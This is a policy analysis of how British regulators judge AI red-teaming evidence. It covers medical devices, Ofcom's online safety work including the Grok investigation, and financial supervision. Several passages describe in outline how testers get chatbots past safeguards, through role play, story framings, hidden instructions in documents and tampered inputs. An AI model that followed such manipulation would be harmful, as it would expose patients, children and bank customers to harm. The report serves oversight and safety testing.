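The MHRA enforces device law in Britain, but it does not normally examine a device's evidence before sale. For higher-risk devices, an approved body, which is an organisation designated by the MHRA and paid by the manufacturer, examines the evidence. A similar arrangement in Europe failed to stop the French company PIP from selling breast implants filled with industrial silicone. For most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk category, the manufacturer declares that its own product complies and registers it with the MHRA.

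Manufacturers have put many AI products in Class I. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* gives the example of TORTUS, which uses a language model to write up consultations. Expert advisers to the MHRA have pointed out that nobody verifies a Class I device's statement of intended purpose when it enters the market. The heart failure app might well qualify for Class I. If so, the company could launch it in Britain before any outsider there had read its red-team report, while the FDA was still asking questions about the same report.

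Draft regulations that the MHRA (2026) published in May would do little to change this. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* says medical software would generally stay in Class I, whereas current EU rules generally put it in Class IIa, which requires an outside assessment. Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises a report in the *Health Service Journal* that a company could certify its own chatbot for people with severe mental illness, in the same category as a walking stick. The comparison is fair in terms of outside scrutiny, but the chatbot's maker would still be legally required to manage risks and report serious incidents.

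Approved bodies don't have a settled method for the AI products that do reach them. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) says these bodies are still working out how to decide when a change to an AI device is significant enough to need a new assessment. It recommends that they check whether the test data and setting represent the places where people will use the product, and that they consider asking for sample outputs. An assessor with clinical experience could learn a good deal from fifty sample answers if the assessor chose the questions.

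### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, where it works with manufacturers to see how well existing rules suit their products. Four products completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025, and seven took part in the second phase, which ended a year later.

One of the pilot's experiments was much like a clinical trial. AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions using guidance from NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes how the company randomly assigned questions to doctors, who answered them with either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which. People then checked every answer for hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that were false or had no basis in the source. They found 23 in the 436 answers from ChatGPT-4o (5.3%) and none in the 436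 from SmartGuideline.

This is better evidence than most red-team reports contain. It has a comparison, blinding, a main outcome chosen in advance and a calculated sample size. But the researchers chose that size to distinguish a rate of about 5% from zero, not to find rare errors. By the rule of three, 436 answers without a hallucination are compatible with a hallucination rate of up to about 0.7%. The questions also came from NICE guidance and the national drug formulary, which the tool was built to search, but doctors in a clinic will ask about patients whom the guidelines don't describe.

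SmartGuideline's few failures to answer suggest where a red team might have looked next. The tool could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". This counts as one omission in a trial, but a red team would try twenty more wordings and check whether any produced a wrong answer rather than no answer.

The risk assessment had a flaw that a reader with no AI knowledge could spot. It scored each kind of error for likelihood and severity, then multiplied the highest likelihood by the highest severity. ChatGPT-4o scored 3 × 3 = 9 and SmartGuideline 2 × 1 = 2. SmartGuideline's hallucinations got the lowest severity score because none had occurred. But an invented dose is equally dangerous however rarely it appears. Giving SmartGuideline's hallucinations the same severity as ChatGPT-4o's would raise its score to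 2 × 3 = 6, which would still make it the safer tool, but by a much smaller margin.

In the second phase, TORTUS tested two safeguards, first in a virtual environment and then on real consultations, where its output did not affect care. One, which removes hallucinated content, worked in both settings. The other, designed to resist adversarial prompts, significantly reduced out-of-scope output in the virtual tests but not in real use, because the clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the system. The MHRA takes this as a warning that manufacturers may prepare for attacks that rarely happen and miss the ordinary variety of clinical work.

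That warning is fair, but the result is weak evidence of whether the safeguard would stop a real attack, because a safeguard may have no measurable effect when there are no attacks. The ordinary notes did reveal a problem that can occur without an attack. Without active safeguards, about 39% of the notes contained possible signs of output beyond the tool's intended purpose, such as giving clinical advice instead of just documenting. With active safeguards, the figure was 20%.

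The Airlock also produced evidence about AI graders, which many red teams rely on. In a project with Philips, a language model scored summaries of radiology reports. It gave high scores too readily and confused omissions with fabrications. The MHRA warned that when one model judges another, the two may share errors that nobody catches. The conclusion from the second phase was that such grading is not sufficient as the only check. An approved body could apply that finding by asking how many of the AI-graded answers a clinician had also read.

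### What clinicians find

The Airlock experiments mostly tested products in expected use, but other researchers have asked clinicians to look for failures on purpose. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes how 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested OpenAI's models with realistic clinical cases. Six medically trained reviewers then checked the answers again. Across four versions of the system, 376 prompts produced 1,504 answers, of which 20.1% were inappropriate because of problems with safety, accuracy, privacy or bias. Newer versions did better overall than GPT-3.5, the oldest, but 21.5% of the answers that GPT-3.5 got right became inappropriate in later versions.

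In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians judged 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions that patients might ask a family doctor. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe ones from 5% to 13%. None of these failures required a jailbreak. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are out of date, but the method is still useful. The physicians could recognise fluent but misleading answers that an automated grader might easily pass.

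Clinicians can miss security flaws. Both studies examined what general-purpose chatbots wrote, not finished products connected to patient records, so their clinicians had no chance to find a route into another patient's file or an instruction hidden in a referral letter. A doctor reviewing the heart failure app might notice the patient in the armchair but not think to tamper with the weight readings from her bathroom scales.

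### Averages and worst cases

Medical regulators have decades of practice in reading clinical trials, and some of that experience carries over to reading red-team reports. A reviewer used to trials will ask how the company chose its cases, what it compared the product with, who judged the results and whether they knew which product they were judging. The SmartGuideline experiment shows that AI testing is better when somebody asks these questions. However, many AI devices reach the US market on the basis of tests with stored images or records, so device reviewers see fewer full trials than drug reviewers do.

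A clinical trial estimates how often something happens among typical patients, so its investigators try to make the sample representative. A red team picks unrepresentative cases on purpose because it is looking for the worst thing that can happen. A reviewer could therefore misread the 20.1% in Chang and colleagues' study as the share of patients who would get a bad answer, or wrongly dismiss it because the prompts were not a random sample. The figure shows that informed people could find failures without much difficulty, and each failure is worth investigating whatever the rate.

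Averages can hide harm even when nobody is attacking the system. The bank's 0.2% failure rate, for example, hid a much higher one on questions about debt. Trial reviewers routinely ask for results by subgroup for this reason. The Airlock explored this problem with DeepX, a tool for assessing skin lesions, whose overall accuracy could conceal poor results on darker skin.

Medical device regulators are less familiar with deliberate attacks. If a drug's side effect affects one patient in 10,000 this year, it will probably affect about one in 10,000 next year. But the number of people who trick an app can go from zero to hundreds a day once somebody posts the trick online. A trial can't estimate that number in advance, because it depends on what attackers learn.

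Device regulators also have an engineering tradition that suits judging red teaming better than clinical trials do. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance says that a company may reasonably leave an ordinary software defect alone if its effect is small or unlikely. A security weakness may need fixing even if it would almost never cause harm by chance, because someone could exploit it. A reviewer who has spent years thinking about how someone might tamper with an insulin pump may therefore judge a red-team report better than an expert on drug trials.

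Medical regulators are probably strongest at deciding what to do about the failures that testers find. In the Airlock's real-world tests, TORTUS had a precision score of 0.989, meaning roughly one item in 90 was wrong. Some expert advisers wanted better than one error in 100 for automated transcription, while clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own notes. Both groups concluded that the severity of errors mattered as well as their number. Medical regulators are used to such discussions, but they still need the red team to find the severe errors first.

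### The National Commission's proposals

HTN reports that 73% of respondents to research for Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare did not think the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. The MHRA set up this independent commission in September 2025, and it published its recommendations a year later after hearing from more than 12,000 people. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), a government announcement, says that ministers accepted all 44 recommendations in October.

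The Independent Commission's most novel proposal would replace the single decision to approve a new AI model with several stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the first stage to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would use the model under close supervision and tight limits until it proved safe enough for fuller authorisation. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring after that, a public source of safety information on each device, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The MHRA's summary of the main proposals does not mention red teaming.

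Supervised use would reveal ordinary failures that laboratory tests miss, as it did with TORTUS, but it is much weaker evidence about failures that are rare or deliberately provoked. A thousand supervised consultations without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious error rate of up to 0.3%, and cooperative clinicians are unlikely to show what a hostile user could do. A sensible sequence would put red teaming before the learner stage and use the failures it found to decide what supervisors should watch for.

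Clinicians supervising the AI may become less careful. In the Airlock pilot, a monitoring project covering 180 reports at two hospitals found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. Tiredness and time pressure were among the causes. The pilot's second phase produced a warning that people tend to check less as they come to trust a product. A regulator can partly test for this by planting a few known errors in the supervised stage and counting how many the clinicians catch.

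The staged route would also do little for products that never enter it. According to HTN, the Commission found that self-declaration in Class I leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood, and said some of these products may need more than self-registration before use. The government has accepted this and the Commission's other recommendations, but until it changes the rules, a manufacturer can still put a Class I product on the British market without showing anyone its red-team report.

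## How communications regulators examine AI testing

A company can launch a chatbot in Britain without showing a red-team report to Ofcom, the communications regulator, because Ofcom doesn't approve online services in advance. Ofcom supervises broadcasters, phone companies and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, many online services. It judges whether these online services do enough to protect everyone from illegal content, and children from some legal content, such as pornography and material that promotes eating disorders.

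### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Act covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users can encounter content from other users. Some chatbots fit one of these descriptions. But Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

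Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces. Suppose a 14-year-old asks how to hide her weight loss from her parents. If a chatbot on a social network tells her and she posts the answer for her friends, the network's duties to protect children apply to that post. If a companion app gives her the same answer in a private conversation, without searching the web, those duties do not apply. This gap could affect many children, since eight in ten in the UK now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

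It can also be hard to tell whether a chatbot counts as a search service. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) discusses ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's results, but does not state whether any particular provider is a regulated search service. A company may therefore not know whether the Act requires it to assess its chatbot's risks.

Parliament responded in April 2026 with two laws, which Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) describes. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, to reduce the risk from illegal content or from the use of AI to commit serious offences. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers restrict children's access to specific services or features. Neither power changes a company's duties until ministers make regulations.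 The first power is also limited to illegal content and serious offences, so it would not cover most advice about hiding weight loss. An age limit could keep the 14-year-old away from the companion app, and Ofcom could check it without judging how well anyone had tested the chatbot.

### Ofcom's powers to obtain evidence

Ofcom's main evidence is each company's own risk assessment. Since March 2025, services with user content or search have had to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content. Since July 2025, those that children are likely to use have also had to assess the risk of harm to children. Companies must assess the effect of any significant change to a service before making it, and adding an image generator to a social network would surely count. The Online Safety Act doesn't mention red teaming, but a company would struggle to defend its assessment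 of a chatbot if nobody had tested whether it could be misused.

Companies do not have to send Ofcom these risk assessments unless it formally asks, according to its freedom of information reply *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*. Outsiders usually can't read them either. *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2026) criticises the Act for relying heavily on risk assessments without letting the public know what happens to them.

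Ofcom can demand the evidence behind an assessment by sending a legally binding information notice. The notice can go to anyone who appears to have relevant information, and can require them to produce information that doesn't exist yet. Ofcom could therefore ask both a social network and the developer of the underlying model for their red-team logs, whereas a bank supervisor usually has to get the developer's results through the bank. Companies sometimes ignore Ofcom's notices. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to answer a notice. A company with a damaging report might accept a £30,000 fine to keep it private, although the maximum penalty is far higher.

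Under the same power, Ofcom can require a company to run a test and can watch the results remotely as they appear. For example, it could watch the company's staff enter prompts from a red-team report into the live chatbot. New prompts might reveal more, but someone would have to know which ones to choose.

Under section 104 of the Act, Ofcom can also require a skilled person report at the company's expense, as financial regulators can. The expert can examine a suspected breach or help Ofcom understand the risk of one. A report could establish whether a company's testers had covered the harms listed in its risk assessment. Ofcom must obtain such a report before it can order a company to use a particular technology to detect terrorist or child abuse content.

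Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. For any of these penalties, Ofcom has to show that the company breached a duty, and poor red teaming is only part of the evidence for that.

### The 2024 paper on red teaming

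Ofcom had studied red teaming before most of these duties took effect. For *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), Ofcom's researchers interviewed experts and companies, reviewed the literature and took part in real exercises. The paper divides red teaming into four stages: planning, attacking, analysing the results and acting on them.

Ofcom illustrates the stages with a fictional social network, used mostly by children, that plans to add a chatbot producing text and images. Because eating disorders are a concern, the company brings in a specialist, agrees on what counts as harmful content and asks the model's developer about known weaknesses. It creates personas for the testers, including a child who stumbles on such content while looking for exercise tips and another who is already ill and knows the code words. The testers write attacks by hand, and a language model turns them into 10,000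 prompts. Classifiers (software that sorts content into categories) then count the harmful answers. The chatbot performs worst on images and is most vulnerable to role play, so the company delays the launch to add filters.

Ofcom's paper advises companies to test both before and after adding safeguards, but the fictional network in its example launches without anyone attacking the new filters. A supervisor who used the example as a template could overlook a missing retest in a real report.

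Ofcom estimates that this exercise would take 12 people a total of 143 working days, not counting computing or the cost of fixes. The AI specialist would work for 38 days, the eating-disorder specialist for 33 and the ten technologists for a combined 72. Running the attacks would take only 55 of the 143 days. If a company reports 10,000 attacks but can show almost no time spent on planning or analysis, even a supervisor who knows nothing about AI has reason to ask what the attacks were for.

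Ofcom acknowledges in the paper that red teaming has limits. Audio and video take longer to review than text, so testers are more likely to miss harmful content. Reviewers also get tired, and one interviewee said they often reach "saturation point" after 20 hours. Classifiers can miss much more than human reviewers. Ofcom cites its own study of hate speech detection, in which one popular tool missed 87% of the real hate speech in a test set. If a grader missed that share of successful attacks, a reported attack success rate of 1% could mean a true rate of nearly 8%.

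Ofcom also warns that a controlled test never fully matches real use, since bad actors may spend hours on something that testers lack the resources to pursue. One expert said companies are less likely to fix a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to reach, because ordinary users don't behave that way. That reasoning may hold for a customer asking for recipes, but a lonely teenager could easily have that many exchanges with a companion chatbot in an evening. The other limitations Ofcom considers inherent are that results from different exercises are hard to compare, that the work can distress testers, and that testing for some illegal content may break the law.

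The industry also has no agreed standard for red teaming, some developers stop outsiders from testing their models, and fixes do not always work. Ofcom cites 2023 research that found ChatGPT and Google's Bard produced as many false narratives as before, five months after their developers reportedly strengthened the safeguards. Users can also remove the safeguards from open models, which anyone can download and modify.

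Ofcom recommends ten practices to companies that choose to red-team:

1. Define the harm clearly, with examples.
2. Set measures of success and a threshold for calling the model unsafe.
3. Build a diverse team with both technical and subject knowledge.
4. Repeat the exercise, ideally after every major change.
5. Match the resources to the risk.
6. Document the methods and share the results as widely as possible.
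7. Be ready to act on the findings.
8. Keep open the option of cancelling the launch.
9. Use other kinds of evaluation as well.
10. Keep up with research.

A non-specialist could check many of these from a company's records. The records would easily show, for example, whether the company set a threshold before testing began. But Ofcom suggests no thresholds, so a company could set a lenient one and pass. Subject knowledge may help a regulator judge testing more than it expects. When Snap paid outside hackers to attack its AI features, a member of its safety team was surprised that many of them "did not know much about AI" but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. Still, judging which weaknesses an entire team has missed is harder than getting past one filter.

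In this discussion paper, Ofcom calls the practices emerging good practice but does not require them, and says it might later recommend red teaming in its codes of practice. Such a recommendation would need careful wording, because a company that follows the measures in a code counts as having met the duty they relate to. If a code said only "conduct red teaming", a company could do it badly and still claim to have met the duty.

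Ofcom has since published discussion papers on AI search and, in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), AI companions. On 16 November it sent ministers draft amendments to its codes on illegal content and the protection of children, which the government published as DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). The red-teaming paper remains a discussion paper.

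Ofcom has also begun some testing of its own. In its *Transparency notice* (2023, last updated August 2026), it announced a plan to send queries to several search and generative AI services to see whether the answers could harm children. The researchers would use developer interfaces, so Anthropic's objection to the American election test may also apply to these results.

### The Grok investigation

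The most prominent test of Ofcom's powers over AI began in January 2026, after widespread reports that people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, an affiliate of the social network X, has its own account on X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

The Online Safety Act applied to X because Grok's images were spreading on a social network. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, and was considering only whether the app had the age checks required for pornography. Ofcom could therefore pursue the company over an illegal image Grok made on X, but not over the same image made in the app.

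Ofcom investigated whether X had assessed the risks properly, including whether it had updated its assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom began sending X binding information requests the week after the investigation opened. In February and March, its researchers also used Ofcom's own accounts to examine X and Grok, which Digital Policy Alert lists as a "behavioural audit".

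Very little of this evidence is public. X answered Ofcom's first questions by 9 January, but Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for the reply. Ofcom did not say in its February update or on its page about the case whether X red-teamed the image feature before launch, or whether Ofcom had asked for the results of any such tests. Its information requests are confidential, so it may well have the results without having said so.

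In this case, a supervisor would need little AI expertise to judge the testing. A tester could have uploaded a photograph of a consenting adult colleague and asked Grok to undress her. If X has no record of anyone trying this, its testing missed an obvious misuse of an image editor. If someone tried it and it worked, the supervisor could ask why X launched the feature anyway. Specialist knowledge would matter more for judging the safeguards that X says it has added since, because people will look for less obvious ways around them.

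Ofcom's investigation was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, when the regulator last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and was making no findings on the duties to protect children. It had also discovered that, under specific conditions, accounts without a verified age could see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

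The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, may examine Grok's design more closely than Ofcom does. It is investigating whether X and xAI built in appropriate safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data.

### Testing that can itself be a crime

A company's red-team report may contain no direct tests for images of child sexual abuse, because British law makes it a crime to make or possess such images, including AI-generated ones. A tester who gets a model to produce one may have committed an offence, and so may a company that keeps the image as evidence. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution". The usual checks therefore don't work, since a supervisor cannot ask the company for sample images or treat the absence of tests as a sign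 of negligence.

Companies can test indirectly whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material. Ofcom's 2024 paper describes a suggestion from Thorn, a child safety organisation, to check separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. A model that can do both can probably combine them. But many general-purpose image models can depict children, and the method can't show whether a filter would block the combination, so a company couldn't use it to check that such a fix works.

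In November 2025, the government announced that ministers would authorise particular organisations to test models under strict conditions. These could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that regulations would protect an authorised tester from prosecution for specified offences committed during testing. The government also widened its original plan to cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and other forms of child abuse such as advice on grooming. The protection can extend to keeping information from the tests, so there could be records to check later.

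The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, only gives the Secretary of State a power to set up the scheme. The government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the testing defence as a delegated power. Ministers must make regulations and then authorise testers before anyone can rely on it. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June. A company without authorisation still risks prosecution if it tests directly for these images.

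A specialist working for Ofcom might be able to run a test that would be a crime for staff at the companies it regulates. According to the factsheet, existing child protection law contains defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes a similar defence for its new offence of making or possessing AI tools designed to create abuse images, and extends it to people who help Ofcom with its online safety work.

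Once the scheme is running, Ofcom will still have to judge the tests. A clean result from an authorised tester would raise the same doubts about effort, method and graders as any other clean result. Other researchers would also find it much harder to repeat the work, because they would need authorisation too.

### Seeing harm after release

Ofcom's main advantage is that it knows what harmful content looks like and can often see it on the live service. Thousands of people saw what Grok was producing, whereas a fraudster's attack on a bank's assistant may leave no public trace. Ofcom's researchers can open accounts, pose as users of different ages and record what they find. Since the summer, Ofcom has planned to use accounts that cannot be traced to it for some compliance checks. Such accounts prevent a company from giving the regulator a safer version of the service than everyone else gets.

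Ofcom can also check whether children are safer, whatever the companies' test reports show. In *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), from a hearing in November, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began. That finding covers online services in general, so it can't show which company's testing was poor, but it is a useful check on the industry's claim that its safeguards work.

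This advantage largely disappears when the conversation is private. No other user sees what a companion chatbot tells a lonely teenager, and the teenager may not recognise it as harmful or want to report it. The Act may not cover the chatbot's replies either. When Ofcom opened an investigation into the companion chatbot Novi, it examined whether the service had the age checks required for pornography, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*. It did not focus on how well anyone had tested the chatbot's conversations. A red-team report would be especially valuable for services like this because Ofcom has so little other evidence.

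The task is harder because Ofcom has estimated that more than 100,000 services may fall under the Act, and many of them change their products constantly. If the invented social network updated its chatbot every week and repeated the full 143-day exercise each time, it would need more than 30 people working on this full-time. Ofcom expects repeat exercises to cost less, and companies can automate part of the work, but nobody will test every update that thoroughly. Ofcom would do better to ask how a company decides which updates need a new red team, and then check a few of those decisions against the record of what changed.

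Many services are also based abroad. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to the Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety says that recovering payments from overseas sites with no UK assets can be particularly difficult (Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt a service only while the service is still breaking the rules, so an operator can withdraw from Britain, leave its fine unpaid and come back later. Griffiths suggested a new power to order urgent action before an investigation is complete. That could stop an obviously dangerous feature quickly, as long as Ofcom acted on the harm it was doing to people and did not wait to decide whether the company had tested it properly.

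## How much AI skill regulators have and can borrow

The largest sector regulators employ AI experts, but building models and analysing data require different skills from breaking into a chatbot. Smaller regulators may have few people with any of these skills.

### Staff, pay and money

According to Insurance Age's *FCA headcount rises to 5,510*, the FCA group had 5,510 staff in the year to March 2026. About one in ten of them (578) worked in data, technology and innovation, 26 more than the year before. FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) puts spending on data and technology at more than £190 million, compared with group operating costs of £826.1 million. Much of that money pays for the FCA's own systems, such as its application forms and its tools for finding scam websites, so the total is a poor guide to whether the FCA could test a bank's assistant.

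Lack of money is probably not what stops the FCA from hiring testers. It charges fees to the firms it regulates and receives no government funding. In March, its reserves for ongoing work stood at 12% of annual spending, above its target range of 6% to 10%, partly because it had recruited more slowly than planned. It also retains staff better, with voluntary turnover down from 15.5% in 2021/22 to 6.0%.

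Pay is more of a problem. Financial Planning Today's *FCA CEO's pay and pension package rises to £559,000* puts median pay at the FCA at £73,002. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, and the leading AI companies pay far more. However, the FCA's accounts list 34 directors below its executive committee who each received between £220,000 and £300,000. The FCA could afford a handful of excellent attackers if it were willing to pay them as much as directors.

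Ofcom built its expertise early, to prepare for the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2023) told a Commons committee that it had about 50 data science and machine learning experts and more than 100 technology experts in all. Some had developed software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, and others had worked on voice cloning or audited machine learning systems for bias and robustness. These figures are three years old, but few regulators of Ofcom's size could have matched them in 2023.

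The Bank of England has deliberately limited AI expertise to part of its staff. Tom Mutton, one of its directors, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that specialists in credit and market risk used to dominate supervision, but knowledge of technology now counts for much more. He said it was unrealistic, though, to train everyone to interrogate an AI model. The Bank wants enough people who can question a firm's most important choices about models and data.

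The MHRA is much smaller than the FCA and regulates medicines and blood products as well as devices. It has learned about AI testing largely by working with manufacturers in the AI Airlock, which took eleven products through its first two phases. Its staff gained direct experience of evaluating AI there, though mostly in ordinary clinical use.

In 2024 the government promised £10 million to build up regulators' AI expertise, which is less than five days of the FCA group's operating costs. At the FCA's average staff cost of about £98,000 per person, it would pay for roughly 100 people for one year, shared among all the regulators. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" that May. The FCA's share would add little to its capacity, but a small regulator with no AI specialists could benefit substantially from hiring two.

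Auditors have found similar shortages across government. In a National Audit Office survey published in 2024, 70% of the public bodies that responded said skills were a barrier to using AI. The Public Accounts Committee reported a year later that half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. Both findings concern government's own use of technology, but regulators recruit from the same pool of people.

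In May 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the oversight of AI in finance. It found that the credit union regulator's guidance on model risk was too limited in scope and detail. The regulator also had no power to examine credit unions' technology suppliers, although the main banking regulators can examine banks' suppliers. More AI experts would have helped with the guidance, but the regulator would still have lacked the legal power to examine suppliers.

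### Data scientists and attackers

Jessica Rusu, who runs data and technology at the FCA, told the Treasury Committee that a data scientist tests a model by examining its inputs and outputs and checking whether the results match what the firm expects. If a model learns to predict chief executives' performance from ten examples, nine of them men, a data scientist can add artificial examples of women to the training data so that the model does not simply reproduce the imbalance.

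This method works well when the test data resemble the cases the model will handle in use. An attacker looks for an input that nobody included in the test data. In Rusu's example, a firm wanted its chatbot to discuss products, and Rusu expected it to refuse questions about a customer's personal situation. A data scientist might send it 1,000 such questions and report that it refused 990. An attacker would read the refusals and then perhaps ask the chatbot for a short story about an adviser whose client has the same salary and debts as the customer.

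Data scientists can still catch many flaws in a red-teaming report, such as a grader that nobody checked, 300 attempts built from only 30 ideas, or a failure rate lowered by including irrelevant prompts. They could also learn to attack AI systems, probably faster than most supervisors. But a regulator that counts all its data staff as AI testers will overestimate how many people can tell which attacks are missing from a report.

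Attackers don't necessarily need a background in AI. Snap found that outsiders who knew little about the technology got past its filters. A persistent fraud investigator with a week of practice might do better than a statistician. Regulators already employ fraud investigators, and would miss the chance to train them as testers if AI training covered only responsible use and data skills.

Rusu said every member of FCA staff had received some AI education, and the FCA reports mandatory training in responsible use, courses for managers and an online platform for data science and AI. This training should help supervisors ask better questions, but it is less likely to help them judge whether a tester tried hard enough.

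### The argument that supervisors do not need the skill

David Geale, the FCA's executive director for payments and digital finance, defended front-line staff's lack of AI skill. "They are not coders," he told the Treasury Committee, and said that supervisors would not look at individual models. A firm has to decide whom a product is for and what should happen to those customers, then test whether it does happen and keep the evidence. The FCA can inspect the original design, the results and the controls in between. It does the same when a person gives the advice, where supervisors aren't expected to understand how the adviser's brain works.

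The second part of the argument is that a named senior manager is liable for the product, and Geale said that not having understood it is no defence. The FCA had already taken enforcement action against a high-cost lender that did not adequately understand its own algorithm and produced poor outcomes for borrowers. On this view, managers who could lose their careers, and who know far more about the product than any regulator could, will hire competent testers themselves.

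Mutton compared the situation with supervising trading. Supervisors cannot check every position in a bank's trading book, so they examine the bank's framework for controlling risk. They also accept that some failures will happen, and ask how quickly the bank would notice, limit the damage and recover. International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* reports that Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, has since called the approach critical to keeping pace with AI.

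Regulators don't need red teaming to find faults that are common and obvious to customers. Suppose a bank's assistant has 100,000 conversations a month and gives obviously wrong answers in 2% of them. If one in twenty of those 2,000 conversations leads to a complaint, the bank will receive about 100 complaints in the first month. A fine, or the threat of one, gives the bank a good reason to fix the fault.

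The managers' own understanding is a weak point, though. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 34% of respondents said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, replied in October 2025 that the understanding a firm needs depends on the risk, and that an AI research assistant requires much less than an AI trading agent. Mutton added that about 70% of the uses in the survey were low-impact. A bank that lets an assistant move customers' money is no longer using it in a low-impact way.

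Chris Coghlan, an MP on the committee, had heard similar assurances in 2007 as an auditor at Deloitte, checking an investment bank's models for collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sold to investors in slices). "I didn't have a clue what was in those models," Coghlan recalled, doubting that anyone at the bank understood them either, except perhaps the mathematicians who built them. If a regulator had asked whether a reputable outside firm had audited the models, the truthful answer would have been yes.

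Hall's reply suggests that a non-specialist could instead have asked which single assumption would do the most damage if it were wrong. The products looked safe because their designers assumed that borrowers in different parts of the United States would not all default together. When borrowers did, the firms that lost most were those that had not realised how much depended on that assumption. A supervisor can ask a bank the same question about its red-team report. If the report lists 300 failed attacks, the answer might well be the assumption that the attacks were independent. The supervisor would still need help to judge whether that assumption held.

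### Harms that appear too late

A supervisor can learn very little about rare and severe harms from outcomes. Suppose a bank's assistant has a weakness that creates a 5% chance each year of criminals emptying thousands of accounts. The chance that this doesn't happen for five years is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The supervisor will therefore probably see five good years, just as they would at a bank without the weakness.

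Liability is weaker here too. If the responsible manager stays for three years, there is an 86% chance that the disaster won't happen in that time. If it does happen, the fine may be much smaller than the damage. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well when firms know more than the regulator about their own risks. It works badly when firms could not pay for all the harm they cause or might escape being held responsible for it, which strengthens the argument for setting safety requirements in advance. Often, an AI firm knows the most about its product but could not pay for the worst damage.

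Geale accepted part of this difficulty when Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, asked whether the FCA would spot a rogue piece of data before it caused trouble. Geale said it would not. The FCA would look for odd results, then expect the firm to correct them and trace the cause. That is reasonable if the first odd result is minor, such as a rude answer, but it is a poor way to deal with serious harm, such as a thousand emptied accounts, because the FCA would act only after the harm was done.

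| Harm | Would outcomes reveal it in time? | Skill most useful before launch |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives the wrong opening hours | Yes, through complaints | Ordinary quality checking |
| It tells a tenant to pay her credit card before her rent | Perhaps not, because she may never connect her eviction with the advice | A debt adviser who reads transcripts |
| A caller hears a stranger's balance | Only if someone notices and reports it | Knowledge of both fraud and attacks on AI |
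| Somebody posts a trick online that empties accounts | No, the losses and the warning come together | Strong attack skill |
| A model update weakens the assistants at twenty banks | Perhaps not at any one bank | Attack skill and data from the whole market |

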